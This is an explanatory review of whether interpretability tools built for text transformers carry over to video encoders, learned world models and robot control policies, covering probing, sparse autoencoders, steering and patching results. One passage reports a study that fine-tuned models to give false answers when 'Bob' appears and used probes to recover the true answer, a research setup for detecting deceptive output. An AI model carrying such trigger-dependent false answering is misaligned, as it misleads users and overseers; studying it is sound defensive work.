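# Do interpretability tools built for text transformers work on video, latent-prediction and robot-control models?

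## The tools, the models, and what transfer would mean

Interpretability research studies what information a trained neural network's internal numbers carry and how the network turns an input into an output. The mechanistic branch of the field looks for causal explanations by changing those numbers and measuring what happens. Researchers developed most of its current tools on large language models, which take in and produce text. They now apply those tools to networks that take in video, predict how a scene will develop, or move a robot arm, and it is not obvious that the tools still work there.

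*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, found that researchers had developed and tested interpretability methods mostly on transformers that generate text one token at a time. The idea of a circuit, a small set of components and connections that accounts for one behaviour, came from earlier work on image classifiers. But the techniques people now use to find circuits and features fit the internal layout of the text transformer, so that layout comes first.

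### Inside a text transformer

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 50,257 of them. The network looks up a vector for each token, and from then on every position in the text has its own running vector, the residual stream. Each layer adds to that vector twice. An attention step brings in information from other positions, and a small feed-forward network (an MLP) then transforms the result at each position separately. Leaving out normalisation, the vector $h_\ell$ after layer $\ell$ is

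$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Because components only ever add, the final vector equals the starting vector plus a long sum of contributions, and a researcher can ask what any one of them contributed. After the last layer $L$, a matrix $W_U$ (the unembedding) converts the vector into one score, or logit, for every entry in the vocabulary:

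$$\text{logits} = W_U h_L$$

The model turns the logits into probabilities, picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

An activation is the vector of numbers the network computes at a given layer and position. Much interpretability work relies on the hypothesis that each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, called a feature, and that adding more of that direction strengthens the concept in the network's computation. Barez and colleagues treat this as a useful approximation with known counterexamples. A second hypothesis, called superposition, is that networks represent more features than their activations have dimensions. That would explain why a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and why researchers look for directions instead of reading neurons one at a time.

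### The tools

With a linear probe, a researcher checks whether activations carry some known quantity. They record the activation $h$ for many inputs whose true label $y$ they already know, fit

$$\hat{y} = W h + b$$

and score the result on inputs they kept out of the fitting (for categories, a softmax turns the output into probabilities). The network under study stays frozen throughout. A good score means the information is present in a form that a linear map can extract. It does not mean that any later layer makes use of it.

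A probe needs labels, so it only finds what someone thought to look for. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the usual answer to that. It is a second, small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. In the Top-k version, an encoder scores every dictionary entry, a rule keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the others to zero, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from what remains:

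$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{enc} h + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{dec} z + b_{dec}, \qquad \text{loss} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2$$

Older versions drop the hard limit and add a penalty $\lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$ to the loss, which keeps most scores at zero but also shrinks the rest. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is a candidate feature. To name it, a person or a language model looks at the inputs that activate it most strongly and describes what they have in common. The method has well-known faults. For example, Barez and colleagues report that entries that almost never activate can make up 10 to 50% of the dictionary in a poorly tuned SAE.

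Once a researcher has a direction $v$, from a probe, an SAE or another source, they can try steering with it by adding a multiple of it to the activation while the model runs, $h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$, and checking whether the output changes as expected. A simple and popular way to get $v$ is to take the average activation over examples that show a behaviour and subtract the average over examples that do not.

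Activation patching is more surgical. Take two prompts, "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is". Run the first and store its activations. Then run the second, overwrite one activation with the stored value, and see how far the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. With $m$ as the measure of the answer, typically the difference between the two logits, the fraction recovered is

$$R = \frac{m_{patched} - m_{corrupted}}{m_{clean} - m_{corrupted}}$$

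where "clean" is the France run and "corrupted" the Italy run. A value near 1 means that this one activation carried most of what distinguishes the two prompts. Repeating the procedure over many components and the connections between them yields a circuit.

The standard example of a circuit is induction. Given the sequence A B C A B, many language models predict C. In small models, researchers traced this to two kinds of attention head. An early head copies information about each token to the position after it, and a later head uses that information to find what followed B the last time. Testing each connection directly requires a separate run, so people often use attribution patching, which multiplies the difference between the clean and corrupted activations by the gradient of $m$. This estimates the effect of every connection with only two forward passes and one backward pass, but the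 estimate is a linear approximation and can be wrong where the network is nonlinear.

Attribution maps stay closer to the surface. They give each part of the input a score for how much it contributed to the output. Integrated gradients, one common method, moves the input gradually from a neutral baseline $x'$ (a black image, say) to the real input $x$ and adds up the gradient along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

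Here $F$ is the output being explained and $i$ indexes a single pixel or number. Such maps are popular and take little compute. But different methods can disagree about the same prediction, and some produce maps that barely depend on the model's learned parameters, which is a reason to doubt that they explain the model.

The last tool, projection onto the vocabulary, is the most tied to text because its results are words. The "logit lens" applies the unembedding matrix to a middle layer's vector, computing $W_U h_\ell$, and lists the top-scoring tokens as if the model had stopped there. Intermediate vectors are not always in the same format as the final-layer vectors the matrix normally takes, so the "tuned lens" first passes them through a small correction fitted for each layer.

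### The models

Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, define a world model as a learned predictive system that approximates

$$P(s', o', r \mid s, a)$$

the probability of the next internal state $s'$, the next observation $o'$ and the reward $r$, given the current state $s$ and an action $a$. That is the reinforcement-learning sense. In the broader sense, which also takes in video models trained without actions, a world model is any learned model whose internal state supports predicting how an environment will change.

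Two kinds of video encoder matter most, and they share a training game: hide parts of a clip and predict what is missing. Both cut the video into patches, small blocks of pixels that play the part of tokens. VideoMAE, from 2022, hides about nine tenths of the patches and trains the network to rebuild their pixels. V-JEPA 2, which Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained at Meta on more than a million hours of internet video, never rebuilds a pixel. It does latent prediction. An encoder $E$ turns the visible patches $x$ into vectors, a predictor $P$ guesses the vectors for the hidden patches, and the training target comes from a slowly updated copy of the encoder, $\bar{E}$, which processes the whole clip $y$:

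$$\text{minimise} \quad \lVert P(\Delta, E(x)) - \mathrm{sg}(\bar{E}(y)) \rVert_1$$

$\Delta$ marks where the hidden patches were, and $\mathrm{sg}$ blocks gradients into the target, which helps keep the system from collapsing to a constant output. The design is meant to let the network ignore details nobody could predict, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree, and use its capacity for things like the path of a moving object. Its activations are therefore an obvious place to look for speed and direction.

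Each V-JEPA 2 patch covers two frames and 16 by 16 pixels. A 16-frame clip at 256 by 256 pixels therefore becomes 2,048 patches, each summarising 1,536 raw colour values. Assran and colleagues also froze the encoder and trained a second predictor on top of it, V-JEPA 2-AC, with under 62 hours of robot video. V-JEPA 2-AC takes in an action and the state of the robot's arm and predicts the vectors of the next frame. Using it to search for actions whose predicted result matches a goal image let real arms in two laboratories pick up and place objects.

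Reinforcement learning has its own learned simulators, which let an agent practise without acting in the real environment. The first three versions of the Dreamer agent compress each observation into a state with a deterministic recurrent part and a random part, and train their behaviour on imagined continuations of that state. IRIS converts each frame into a short sequence of codes from a learned codebook, and its transformer predicts the next codes much as a language model predicts words. DIAMOND generates the next frame of a game directly as an image, starting from noise and removing it over several steps, based on the earlier frames and the player's actions.

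Vision-language-action (VLA) policies turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. OpenVLA is the closest of these to a language model. It builds on Llama 2, an open language model from Meta, and outputs each movement as tokens, each representing one of 256 bins along one dimension of motion. π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, and NVIDIA's GR00T models for humanoid robots instead use an action expert, a separate part of the network that generates a short sequence of movements conditioned on the vision-language part.

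These action experts use flow matching. In training, the system mixes a real movement sequence $A$ with random noise $\varepsilon$ in some proportion $\tau$, giving $A^\tau = \tau A + (1-\tau)\varepsilon$, and the network learns to output the direction from noise to data, $A - \varepsilon$. To act, it starts from pure noise and follows its own learned velocity $v_\theta$ in small steps, with $o$ standing for the images, instruction and robot state:

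$$A^{\tau+\delta} = A^\tau + \delta \, v_\theta(A^\tau, \tau, o)$$

So one decision takes several passes through the action expert, and the output is a list of real numbers.

| Model | Takes in | Produces | Passes per output |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoMAE | visible patches | pixels of hidden patches | one |
| V-JEPA 2 | visible patches | vectors for hidden patches | one |
| V-JEPA 2-AC | frame vectors, arm state, action | vectors for the next frame | one per time step |
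| Dreamer (versions 1 to 3) | frames, actions | next state, image, reward | one per time step |
| IRIS | frame codes, actions | codes of the next frame, reward | one per code |
| DIAMOND | past frames, actions | next frame | several |
| OpenVLA | image, instruction | action tokens | one per token |
| π0.5, GR00T | images, instruction, robot state | continuous movements | several in the action expert |

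A VLA policy need not be a world model. It is trained to reproduce a demonstrator's movements, and a network can do that without representing what happens next. Whether a given policy does represent the future has to be tested. The same questions arise either way, because a VLA policy shares with world models the features that cause problems for the tools. It takes in continuous images, outputs movements, and acts in a physical world that responds to those movements. It also contains a transformer, with a residual stream to probe and steer.

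### Which assumptions fail

*One Lens, Many Worlds* (Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) says that standard interpretability software assumes a stack of attention blocks working on a sequence of tokens. The software has no built-in way to represent an action, an environment step, a rollout of many steps, an imagined future, or an internal state that mixes continuous and discrete parts. The paper says that world models violate all of these assumptions. *Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) adds the differences that come from vision itself.

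Text tokens are discrete and readable. Swapping "France" for "Italy" changes one token and leaves the rest of the prompt alone, which is why activation patching on text can isolate a change so cleanly. Reversing the direction of a rolling ball in a video changes pixels in many patches across many frames, along with the shadow and whatever the ball passes in front of. Video patches also have no readable vocabulary. To label an SAE feature on text, a researcher reads a list of snippets. Labeling one on video means watching many clips and guessing whether they share a motion, a texture or a camera angle.

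The missing output vocabulary is probably a bigger obstacle. The logit lens needs one by definition. Patching needs a number $m$ to measure, and text models already provide one in the logit difference. V-JEPA 2 outputs vectors that people can't read, so a researcher has to choose a substitute, perhaps the distance between predicted and actual vectors, and that choice affects the finding. Robot policies' outputs are easier to interpret, since a movement of three centimetres to the left has a plain meaning. OpenVLA even keeps a vocabulary, though its action tokens stand for values on a numerical scale, and neighbouring tokens are nearly interchangeable.

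Most circuit work also explains how a single forward pass produces one token. DIAMOND and the flow-matching policies run the same layers several times for each output, so "the activation at layer 12" could mean any of several vectors, one per pass. A researcher patching that activation must choose whether to overwrite it at the first refinement step, the last, or all of them.

Actions and rollouts are the remaining problem. Language models also feed their output back into their input, and Barez and colleagues note that researchers struggle to explain even their behaviour when it unfolds over many tokens. In robot control, the input also depends on the physical world. Between decisions, the gripper moves, the cup slides, and the camera returns a different picture. If an edit to the activations changes the first movement slightly, every later input differs too, so comparing the two runs layer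 by layer stops making sense after a few steps. A learned simulator feeds its own predictions back in as input, which makes replay easier, but its prediction errors accumulate.

No model breaks every assumption. V-JEPA 2 without actions has no readable inputs or vocabulary, but it still uses a single pass. IRIS has a discrete vocabulary, but humans can't read it. The answer will therefore probably differ between models.

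### Software beyond text

Challagundla and colleagues think the obstacle is the software, not the models, and they built WorldModelLens to show it. Probing, patching and SAEs all involve recording an activation, perhaps overwriting it, and observing an effect, so they define a small typed interface that any world model can implement. Four required functions encode an observation into a latent state, advance that state (with an action, if the model uses actions), supply the starting state and draw a random sample. Five optional functions decode an image, predict reward, predict whether the episode continues, choose an action and estimate value. Each model declares which optional functions it has. DreamerV3 declares all five, and I-JEPA, a latent-prediction model for still images, declares none.

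A software layer on top of this stores activations by component name and time step. It can also roll the model forward without new observations, or replay a recorded episode with one activation overwritten to see how the model's predicted future changes. In a model like Dreamer, the software can compute a "surprise" at each step, which is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the state the model inferred after receiving the observation and the state it had predicted beforehand. Ordinary language-model tools have no equivalent measurement.

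The design is sensible engineering, but it is thin evidence that the methods transfer. The only full demonstration is on I-JEPA, and its only reported result is a comparison between the image patches that attention heads weight most and those that integrated gradients scores highest. The two rankings hardly agree, with a correlation indistinguishable from zero in three of the predictor's four layers and modest in the fourth. This is a useful warning against reading attention as explanation. But I-JEPA has no time dimension, actions or rollout, so the demonstration doesn't test the features the software adds. Some of the adapters for other models re-implement an architecture without loading its published weights. Work on V-JEPA and on Cosmos, NVIDIA's video world models, was still in progress, and the list of supported models contains no VLA policy. A flow-matching model would also need an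 index for the refinement step within each time step, which the storage scheme lacks.

The slowdown looks bearable, at least on preliminary figures. A step of I-JEPA took 203 milliseconds without recording points, 227 with them in place but idle, and 1,360 when storing every activation.

Prisma gives more than 75 image and video transformers a common interface modelled on TransformerLens, the standard interpretability library for language models. It supports patching, automatic circuit search and SAE training on these models, which include two video encoders, ViViT and the first V-JEPA. Joseph and colleagues also released more than 80 pretrained sparse dictionaries. The ones they document are for the image encoders CLIP and DINO, and expand activations of 768 numbers into 49,152 candidate features. They argue that vision needs its own tools rather than adapted language libraries, partly because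 vision models learn by matching or reconstruction and their outputs have to be decoded differently from a language model's logits.

### A precedent where only the architecture changed

*Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2025) is one fairly clean test of transfer. It applies methods from transformer language models to Mamba and RWKV, two recurrent architectures. A recurrent network carries a compressed state forward from token to token, while a transformer can access all the earlier tokens directly. The inputs were still text, and the models still predicted the next token by producing logits over a vocabulary.

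Most of the tools worked on recurrent models without modification. The tuned lens outperformed the logit lens at every layer, and its predictions improved steadily with depth, as they do in transformers. The tuned lens only needs layers that add to a running vector, which recurrent models also have.

To test probing, the researchers fine-tuned models to answer questions wrongly when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and correctly when "Alice" did. They trained probes on easy questions with "Alice" in the prompt and tested them on hard questions with "Bob", where the model's stated answer was false. The best probe recovered the true answer with a score of 0.78 on Mamba and 0.75 on a comparable transformer, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A related detector for unusual activations did slightly worse on Mamba.

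Steering transferred less completely. On two-way multiple-choice questions, it shifted the probability of the target behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba, compared with 0.2 in the matching transformer, and it had little or no effect on sycophancy and refusal in either model. The larger RWKV model responded less than Llama 2 but more consistently. Paulo and colleagues could also steer through the recurrent state, which the transformer lacks. Adding a "use French" vector to that state once, just before the reply, was enough to get a story about a dog in French. Later, *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* reported an average gain of 8.27% on six benchmarks, across five models, from rescaling a few identified activations.

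This is encouraging, but it is the easy case, because everything that made the tools convenient on text was still there. Paulo and colleagues did not try circuit analysis, so their result covers extracting information and steering behaviour, but leaves open whether anyone could explain the model's computation.

### Three levels of transfer

Whether a tool transfers is therefore three separate questions, because a tool can let a researcher read information out of a model, control the model through what they read, or explain its mechanism step by step. Each question needs different evidence and a different baseline to rule out trivial explanations.

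Reading a quantity from a model's activations requires a simple probe that predicts it on new inputs. The probe might succeed because it learned the task itself, or because the quantity was already easy to get from the input. To rule out the first explanation, Barez and colleagues recommend control tasks, in which the same probe learns random labels. The gap between its real and random scores shows how much of its performance depends on structure in the activations. For the second, they suggest also fitting the probe to random representations. This check is especially useful for video, because the position of a bright ball is already in the pixels and an untrained network will pass much of that information along. A probe on the raw pixels is a good further check.

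To demonstrate control, an intervention must move the output in the direction predicted beforehand, have a larger effect at higher strength, and leave unrelated behaviour alone. The natural baseline is to add a random direction of the same size to the activations. This matters especially for robots, because almost any large change to the activations will make a robot drop the cup, so failure alone shows only that the intervention did damage. The intervention should also be compared with rewording the instruction. If rewording slows the arm just as well, the feature has added little in practice. Steering that works on the examples used to build it often weakens on new ones, so the test has to include unfamiliar scenes and, for a policy, whole episodes.

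Claims about mechanism require the most evidence. Researchers have to identify the components of a circuit, state what each one computes and from which inputs, and then test that account. Removing the circuit should break the behaviour, and running it alone, with everything else set to reference values, should preserve the behaviour. Both results should be compared with those for random sets of components of the same size. This standard is hard to meet even for text models. Barez and colleagues say that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of a behaviour. They also point out that a behaviour can survive the removal of a component it normally uses, because a backup route takes over.

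Success at one level does not guarantee success at the next. A probe can find a quantity that the model never uses, and a steering vector can work without anyone knowing why. Researchers have located and causally tested a mechanism in language models without gaining reliable control over the behaviour it supports, so an engineer who found a convincing circuit in a robot policy might still not know how to make the arm slow down.

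## Probing: what it shows when a physical quantity can be decoded

To probe a network, a researcher fits a regression that predicts labels from the network's activations. Every network has activations, so probing doesn't require an output vocabulary, an output produced in a single pass, or a transformer architecture. That makes it the easiest of the text tools to carry over to video and robotics.

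The labels are often better than they are for text. People can disagree about whether a sentence is sycophantic, but a physics simulator stores the position, speed and contact force of every object as exact numbers, and an Atari game keeps the ball's coordinates in its memory. For such quantities researchers usually score a probe on held-out data with

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

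where $\bar{y}$ is the average true value. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average every time. A negative score is worse than that, usually because the probe fitted noise in its training set. Neighbouring frames of a video are almost identical, so the held-out data should consist of whole clips. Otherwise the test mostly repeats the training set.

### Present, linear, used

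Suppose a probe predicts a ball's speed from a network's activations with an $R^2$ of 0.9. The activations may only contain information about the speed. The network may also represent the speed linearly, so that moving along one direction in activation space corresponds to a faster ball. Or the network may use the speed to compute its output. Each of these claims needs its own controls, and the first is easily mistaken for the last.

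Decoding a physical quantity from a network's activations shows less than it may seem to. The network computes those activations from its input, so they can't contain information about the scene that the input lacked. Training can change how easily a simple probe extracts that information, so a probe's score means little unless it is compared with scores from raw pixels and an untrained network.

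Probing an untrained copy of the model for comparison can change the conclusion. In *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained small latent-prediction models on recordings of a real robot arm and probed them for the current force at its wrist. A model that received the force reading as an input, and also had to predict it, scored 0.91 before training and 0.88 after, so training did not make the current force easier to decode. Training did raise the score for the force 0.4 seconds later, from 0.38 to 0.47.

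To check whether a quantity is encoded linearly, researchers compare a linear probe with a small nonlinear one. If the two score about the same, there is a direction that researchers could try steering along. If only the nonlinear probe succeeds, the information is present but no single direction carries it. A more powerful probe is also more likely to have computed the quantity itself instead of reading it from the model.

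Use requires an intervention that moves the output in the predicted direction and does so better than a random push of the same size.

### A discrete and a continuous simulator of the same games

The closest comparison of a discrete and a continuous world model comes from Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, who probed IRIS and DIAMOND on the Atari games Breakout and Pong. IRIS uses 16 codes per frame, from a codebook of 512, and a ten-layer transformer. DIAMOND does its denoising with a U-Net, a network that shrinks the picture through several encoder stages to a narrow bottleneck and enlarges it again through decoder stages. Skip connections carry detail straight across from encoder to decoder. Zhang recorded activations throughout both networks for 10,000 frames per game, took the true values from the game's memory, and fitted a linear probe and a small MLP to each layer.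 These are the best-layer $R^2$ values for Breakout:

| Probe | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Random network | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
| Shuffled labels | −0.51 | −0.49 | −0.53 | −0.52 |
| IRIS, linear | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS, MLP | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, linear | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
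| DIAMOND, MLP | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

The paddle and score columns can't be used to judge either model, because raw pixels do just as well. The ball columns are more informative, though the baselines look too weak. The random network failed even on the paddle, which can be decoded almost perfectly from pixels, and it did worse than shuffled labels. An untrained network normally preserves much of the information in its input, so a score of −1.14 suggests that the regression failed. The pixel probe may have had the same problem with the ball, because a 64 by 64 colour frame has 12,288 values, more than the 8,000 frames available for each fit.

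In IRIS, a probe for the ball's horizontal position already scores 0.83 on the encoder that produces the codes, and only about 0.85 on the transformer layers. The probe therefore mostly picks up information the tokenizer has already encoded. Zhang suggests that the tokenizer handles where things are and the transformer handles how they move. This is plausible, but the study can't confirm it because Zhang did not probe for the ball's velocity.

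A linear probe can find the ball at any layer of IRIS, but in DIAMOND its success can depend on the layer. Its scores in DIAMOND start as low as −1.45 in the early encoder stages, peak at 0.81 in the bottleneck, and fall again in the decoder. At one decoder stage the linear probe scored −0.27 and the MLP 0.91, which shows that the information is present but not linear. The architecture alone doesn't explain this pattern, because in Pong the linear probe scored 0.95 at the same stage. It is also unclear whether discrete codes have anything to do with the difference between the models, since IRIS is a transformer and DIAMOND is a U-Net.

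Zhang also tested whether IRIS uses the probed representations, by adding multiples of the probe direction to layer 5 and measuring how much the probabilities of the next code changed. The change grew steadily with the size of the multiple, with correlations of 0.96 and above. Zhang concludes that the model uses these representations, but I don't think that follows.

 

Pushing activations further in almost any direction will change the output more, but Zhang reports no random direction for comparison. Zhang also doesn't report whether the predicted ball moved the way the probe direction implies. The effect was small for the ball, with a KL divergence of 0.002 against 0.033 for the paddle, and Zhang gives no intervention result for DIAMOND. The study therefore supports the claim that the probed quantities are present in the activations and, at the right layers, linearly encoded, but it doesn't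 establish whether the models use them.

### Recurrent models

Velocity is a harder test than position, because a single frame doesn't contain it. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) probed DreamerV3 and two world models that predict latent states without reconstructing images, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel, on simple simulated tasks such as swinging up a pole on a cart. They expressed each probe's error as a percentage of the error with shuffled labels. It was 0 to 7% for positions in most conditions and 3 to 22% for velocities, with models trained from pixels clearly worse than models that received the true state.

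They then tested something a probe can't: whether the model moves its state forward correctly. Starting from the beginning of an episode, they rolled the latent state forward $H$ steps using only the recorded actions. They compared the result $\hat{z}_H$ with the latent state $z_H$ that the encoder infers from the real frames:

$$\mathrm{LRC}(H) = R^2(z_H, \hat{z}_H)$$

They call this latent rollout consistency. In a demonstration, they replaced the learned model with the true simulator and added noise to its transitions. Probes still scored a perfect 1, but consistency and reward fell. Each probe reads a single state, so it can't detect errors in the step from one state to the next.

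Trained agents showed the same gap, earning high reward despite poor rollouts. When the researchers removed TD-MPC2's reward, value and policy heads and planned with its latent dynamics alone, the pixel-based pendulum and cart-pole agents lost much of their reward. Apparently the heads had been compensating for a bad model. Supplying true velocities to the pixel-based cart-pole agent raised its ten-step consistency from about 30% to 81% but barely changed its reward, and supplying them to DreamerV3 did not help. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider present these results as counterexamples from tiny environments and do not generalize to all latent world models.

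Evidence about use in Dreamer is thinner. Sobotka, Ijspeert and Bellegarda (2025), in *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3*, found that the agent stores memories sparsely and that small extracted subnetworks keep its full task performance. A more direct test comes from a custom model. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, trained a recurrent network with a 192-number state to predict two colliding discs from noisy coordinates. They edited that state once, using only four directions $U_4$:

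$$z^* = z + U_4 c$$

A linear map computes the four coefficients $c$ from the current physical state and the requested change in velocity. After the edit, the model ran for 12 steps without further observations or corrections and followed the intended new trajectory. The edit also passed controls that included random and wrong-target edits. The result met a replication rule, set in advance, that required success in at least two of three freshly trained networks. Position edits failed the specificity controls, so even in this small model the method worked only for velocity.

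A follow-up, *Compact but Moving* (Chen and Liu, 2026), complicates the idea of a fixed "velocity direction". One step after the edit, only 0.8 to 13.7% of it (in squared length) lay in the original four directions. When Chen and Liu carried those directions forward with the derivative of the model's own update, the moved directions captured 87 to 97%. The edit stayed mostly within a few directions, but those directions depended on the state and the time step. A probe fitted at one time step may therefore give the wrong direction for steering a few steps later.

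### Video generators

A diffusion generator normally starts from noise, so it has no activations for an existing clip with known labels. To obtain them, Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026), in *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, rendered clips of rolling, colliding and thrown balls and added a chosen amount of noise. They then recorded activations during one denoising pass in each of three open models, Wan 2.1, CogVideoX-1.5 and Open-Sora 2.0. As a baseline, they fitted the same linear probe to the model's input, which was the noisy compressed video plus the clean first frame.

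Probes on Wan and CogVideoX scored best while the input was still mostly noise, while those on Open-Sora scored best only from around the middle of denoising. Even with the cleanest input measured, probes for gravity and launch angle beat the baseline by 0.40 to 0.69 in all three models. With shuffled labels, the average $R^2$ was −0.056. Kneifl and colleagues conclude that the transformer constructs the physical information, but strictly speaking it can't, since everything it computes comes from its input and noise. The result does show that the transformer gathers evidence scattered thinly over many frames into a form that a linear probe can read, which is a nontrivial computation for a quantity like gravity.

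The information is mostly in the tokens around the ball. Averaging over only those tokens, 1 to 2% of the total, gave better scores than averaging over all of them. Direction could still be decoded to some extent from a same-sized region that mirrored the ball's path elsewhere in the picture, which shows that a motion probe can pick up position. There is also evidence that the model uses the information about rolling direction, because adding a probe's direction vector to the activations could reverse the motion in the generated video. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) also uses a probe to intervene, in this case on VideoMAE. The probe takes seconds to fit, and the model doesn't need retraining.

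Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, instead ran the generator's sampling process backwards, from a real video towards noise, because adding random noise can take the model off the path it would normally follow. They trained linear probes to tell physically possible clips from impossible ones. Probes on a small version of Wan averaged 81.27% across two benchmarks, compared with 71.36% for probes on a large V-JEPA 2 encoder. The same probe scored 50%, which is chance, on the compressed video that the generator takes as input.

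They also added noise to one transformer block at a time during generation and measured how much the plausibility probe's output changed for the finished video. According to Kneifl and colleagues' summary, the depths where physics is easiest to decode differ from those with the most causal influence. But because the effect was measured with the probe, a change in its output could mean that the video became strange in some other way the probe responds to.

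### Does the training objective matter?

If latent prediction encourages a network to represent physics, probes should decode physical information more accurately from V-JEPA than from models that rebuild pixels or generate video. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli et al., 2026) compares the V-JEPA and VideoMAE families with LTX-Video, a diffusion generator. It uses a linear probe, an MLP and an "attentive" probe, a small attention network that reads the whole token sequence instead of the average of the tokens.

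One benchmark was IntPhys2, whose scenes each contain two possible and two impossible clips. A scene counts as correct only if both possible clips score above both impossible ones, so random ranking succeeds one time in six. The other, an adapted version of Minimal Video Pairs (MVP), requires correct answers on both of two nearly identical videos, where random guessing succeeds one time in four. The best-layer results, in percent, were:

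| Model | IntPhys2, linear | IntPhys2, attentive | MVP, linear | MVP, attentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 48.4 | 64.7 | 47.5 | 95.0 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 38.6 | 66.0 | 47.9 | 94.4 |
| VideoMAE | 31.4 | 73.9 | 35.8 | 91.9 |
| VideoMAE-v2 | 51.0 | 58.8 | 36.0 | 89.9 |
| LTX-Video | 49.7 | 48.4 | 50.2 | 83.0 |

No training objective performs best overall. On IntPhys2, VideoMAE ranks last with a linear probe but first with an attentive one. The test set has only 51 scenes, and V-JEPA 2's score with the attentive probe varied by almost 12 points between runs. When Punzo and colleagues compared V-JEPA and VideoMAE models of matched size, most differences between model families were not statistically significant.

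These results seem to contradict Esmati and colleagues, who ranked diffusion models above encoders. The type of probe probably explains much of the difference. Esmati and colleagues used linear probes, and LTX-Video is also at or near the top of both benchmarks here when the probes are linear. It falls behind only when the probe can do more computation. Over half of the adapted MVP pairs come from InfLevel, one of the two benchmarks that Esmati and colleagues used.

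Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026) make a stronger case for latent prediction in *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling*. They used identical attentive probes to recognise actions from four encoders of matched size, then damaged the videos. With many patches missing, V-JEPA 2.1 kept 46.1% accuracy, while VideoPrism, a Google encoder trained partly by matching video to text, fell to 2.7%. VideoPrism's activations still had a cosine similarity above 0.98 to those for the undamaged videos, so stable activations don't guarantee that a probe can still recognise the action.

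They then gave each frozen encoder the same kind of action-conditioned predictor and planner and tested it on a simulated manipulation task. Both V-JEPA models succeeded in nearly every episode, while VideoPrism and VideoMAEv2 failed in most. Task success is better evidence of usefulness than a probe score. The encoders still differ in their training data, although the original V-JEPA came close to V-JEPA 2 on the robustness tests with about a tenth of the data.

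Tan and colleagues provide the most controlled evidence, because they trained their own models and changed one thing at a time. In their simulator, PokeWorld, a robot finger pushes objects that look identical but differ in mass, drag and stiffness. They first trained a supervised network on the raw observations to estimate how well each property could be recovered. Its $R^2$ for stiffness was 0.78.

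Probes for stiffness scored −0.01 on a latent-prediction model that received touch readings as input but didn't have to predict them, 0.43 on one that had to predict touch without receiving it, and 0.50 on one that did both. Stiffness barely affects how the object looks as it moves, so encoding it would do little to help a model that predicts only visual latents. Training a model to predict further ahead also made position easier to decode in one setting, where probes recovered it with an $R^2$ of 0.05 from a model trained to predict only the next step and 0.90 from one that also predicted 4 and 16 steps ahead.

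Tan and colleagues also showed that a linear probe's score can't establish whether a model uses a quantity, or uses it correctly. Drag was hard to read from one model's latent state during contact, yet the model forecast shorter glides as drag increased, at almost exactly the right rate. Another model was trained with extra targets that made drag explicit. A probe could read drag from its latent state almost perfectly on glides, but the model wrongly forecast that objects would glide further when drag was higher.

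### V-JEPA 2's latents as symbols

*Probing the Latent World* (Liu, 2026) tried a readout without labels. Liu froze V-JEPA 2 and trained a small codebook that replaces each latent vector with the nearest of eight symbols. Five of the eight symbols appeared in the data. Liu then compared how often each symbol occurred in pairs of human action categories, chosen to differ in grasp angle, object shape or motion timing.

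The differences were statistically significant in all three comparisons but small. The symbols carried 0.036 to 0.117 bits about the category, or 1.2 to 3.9% of the three bits that eight symbols could hold. A choice between two categories contains at most one bit, so 4 to 12% is arguably the fairer figure, but it is still low. Liu suggests that V-JEPA 2 represents different actions through a shared physical core, but such a small codebook may equally well have discarded most of the detail. The action categories are also only stand-ins for physics, because videos of two activities differ in background and clothing as well as in grip. The method yields discrete units that people can count and compare, but nobody can yet say what any of them means.

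### When prediction error counts as surprise

A latent-prediction model's error in predicting upcoming frames provides a second readout, which needs no trained probe. Developmental psychologists infer what infants expect from how long the infants look at impossible events, and researchers have similarly used prediction error to measure a model's surprise at physically impossible events. But an unusual colour, a fast movement or a scene that is hard to predict could also cause a high error.

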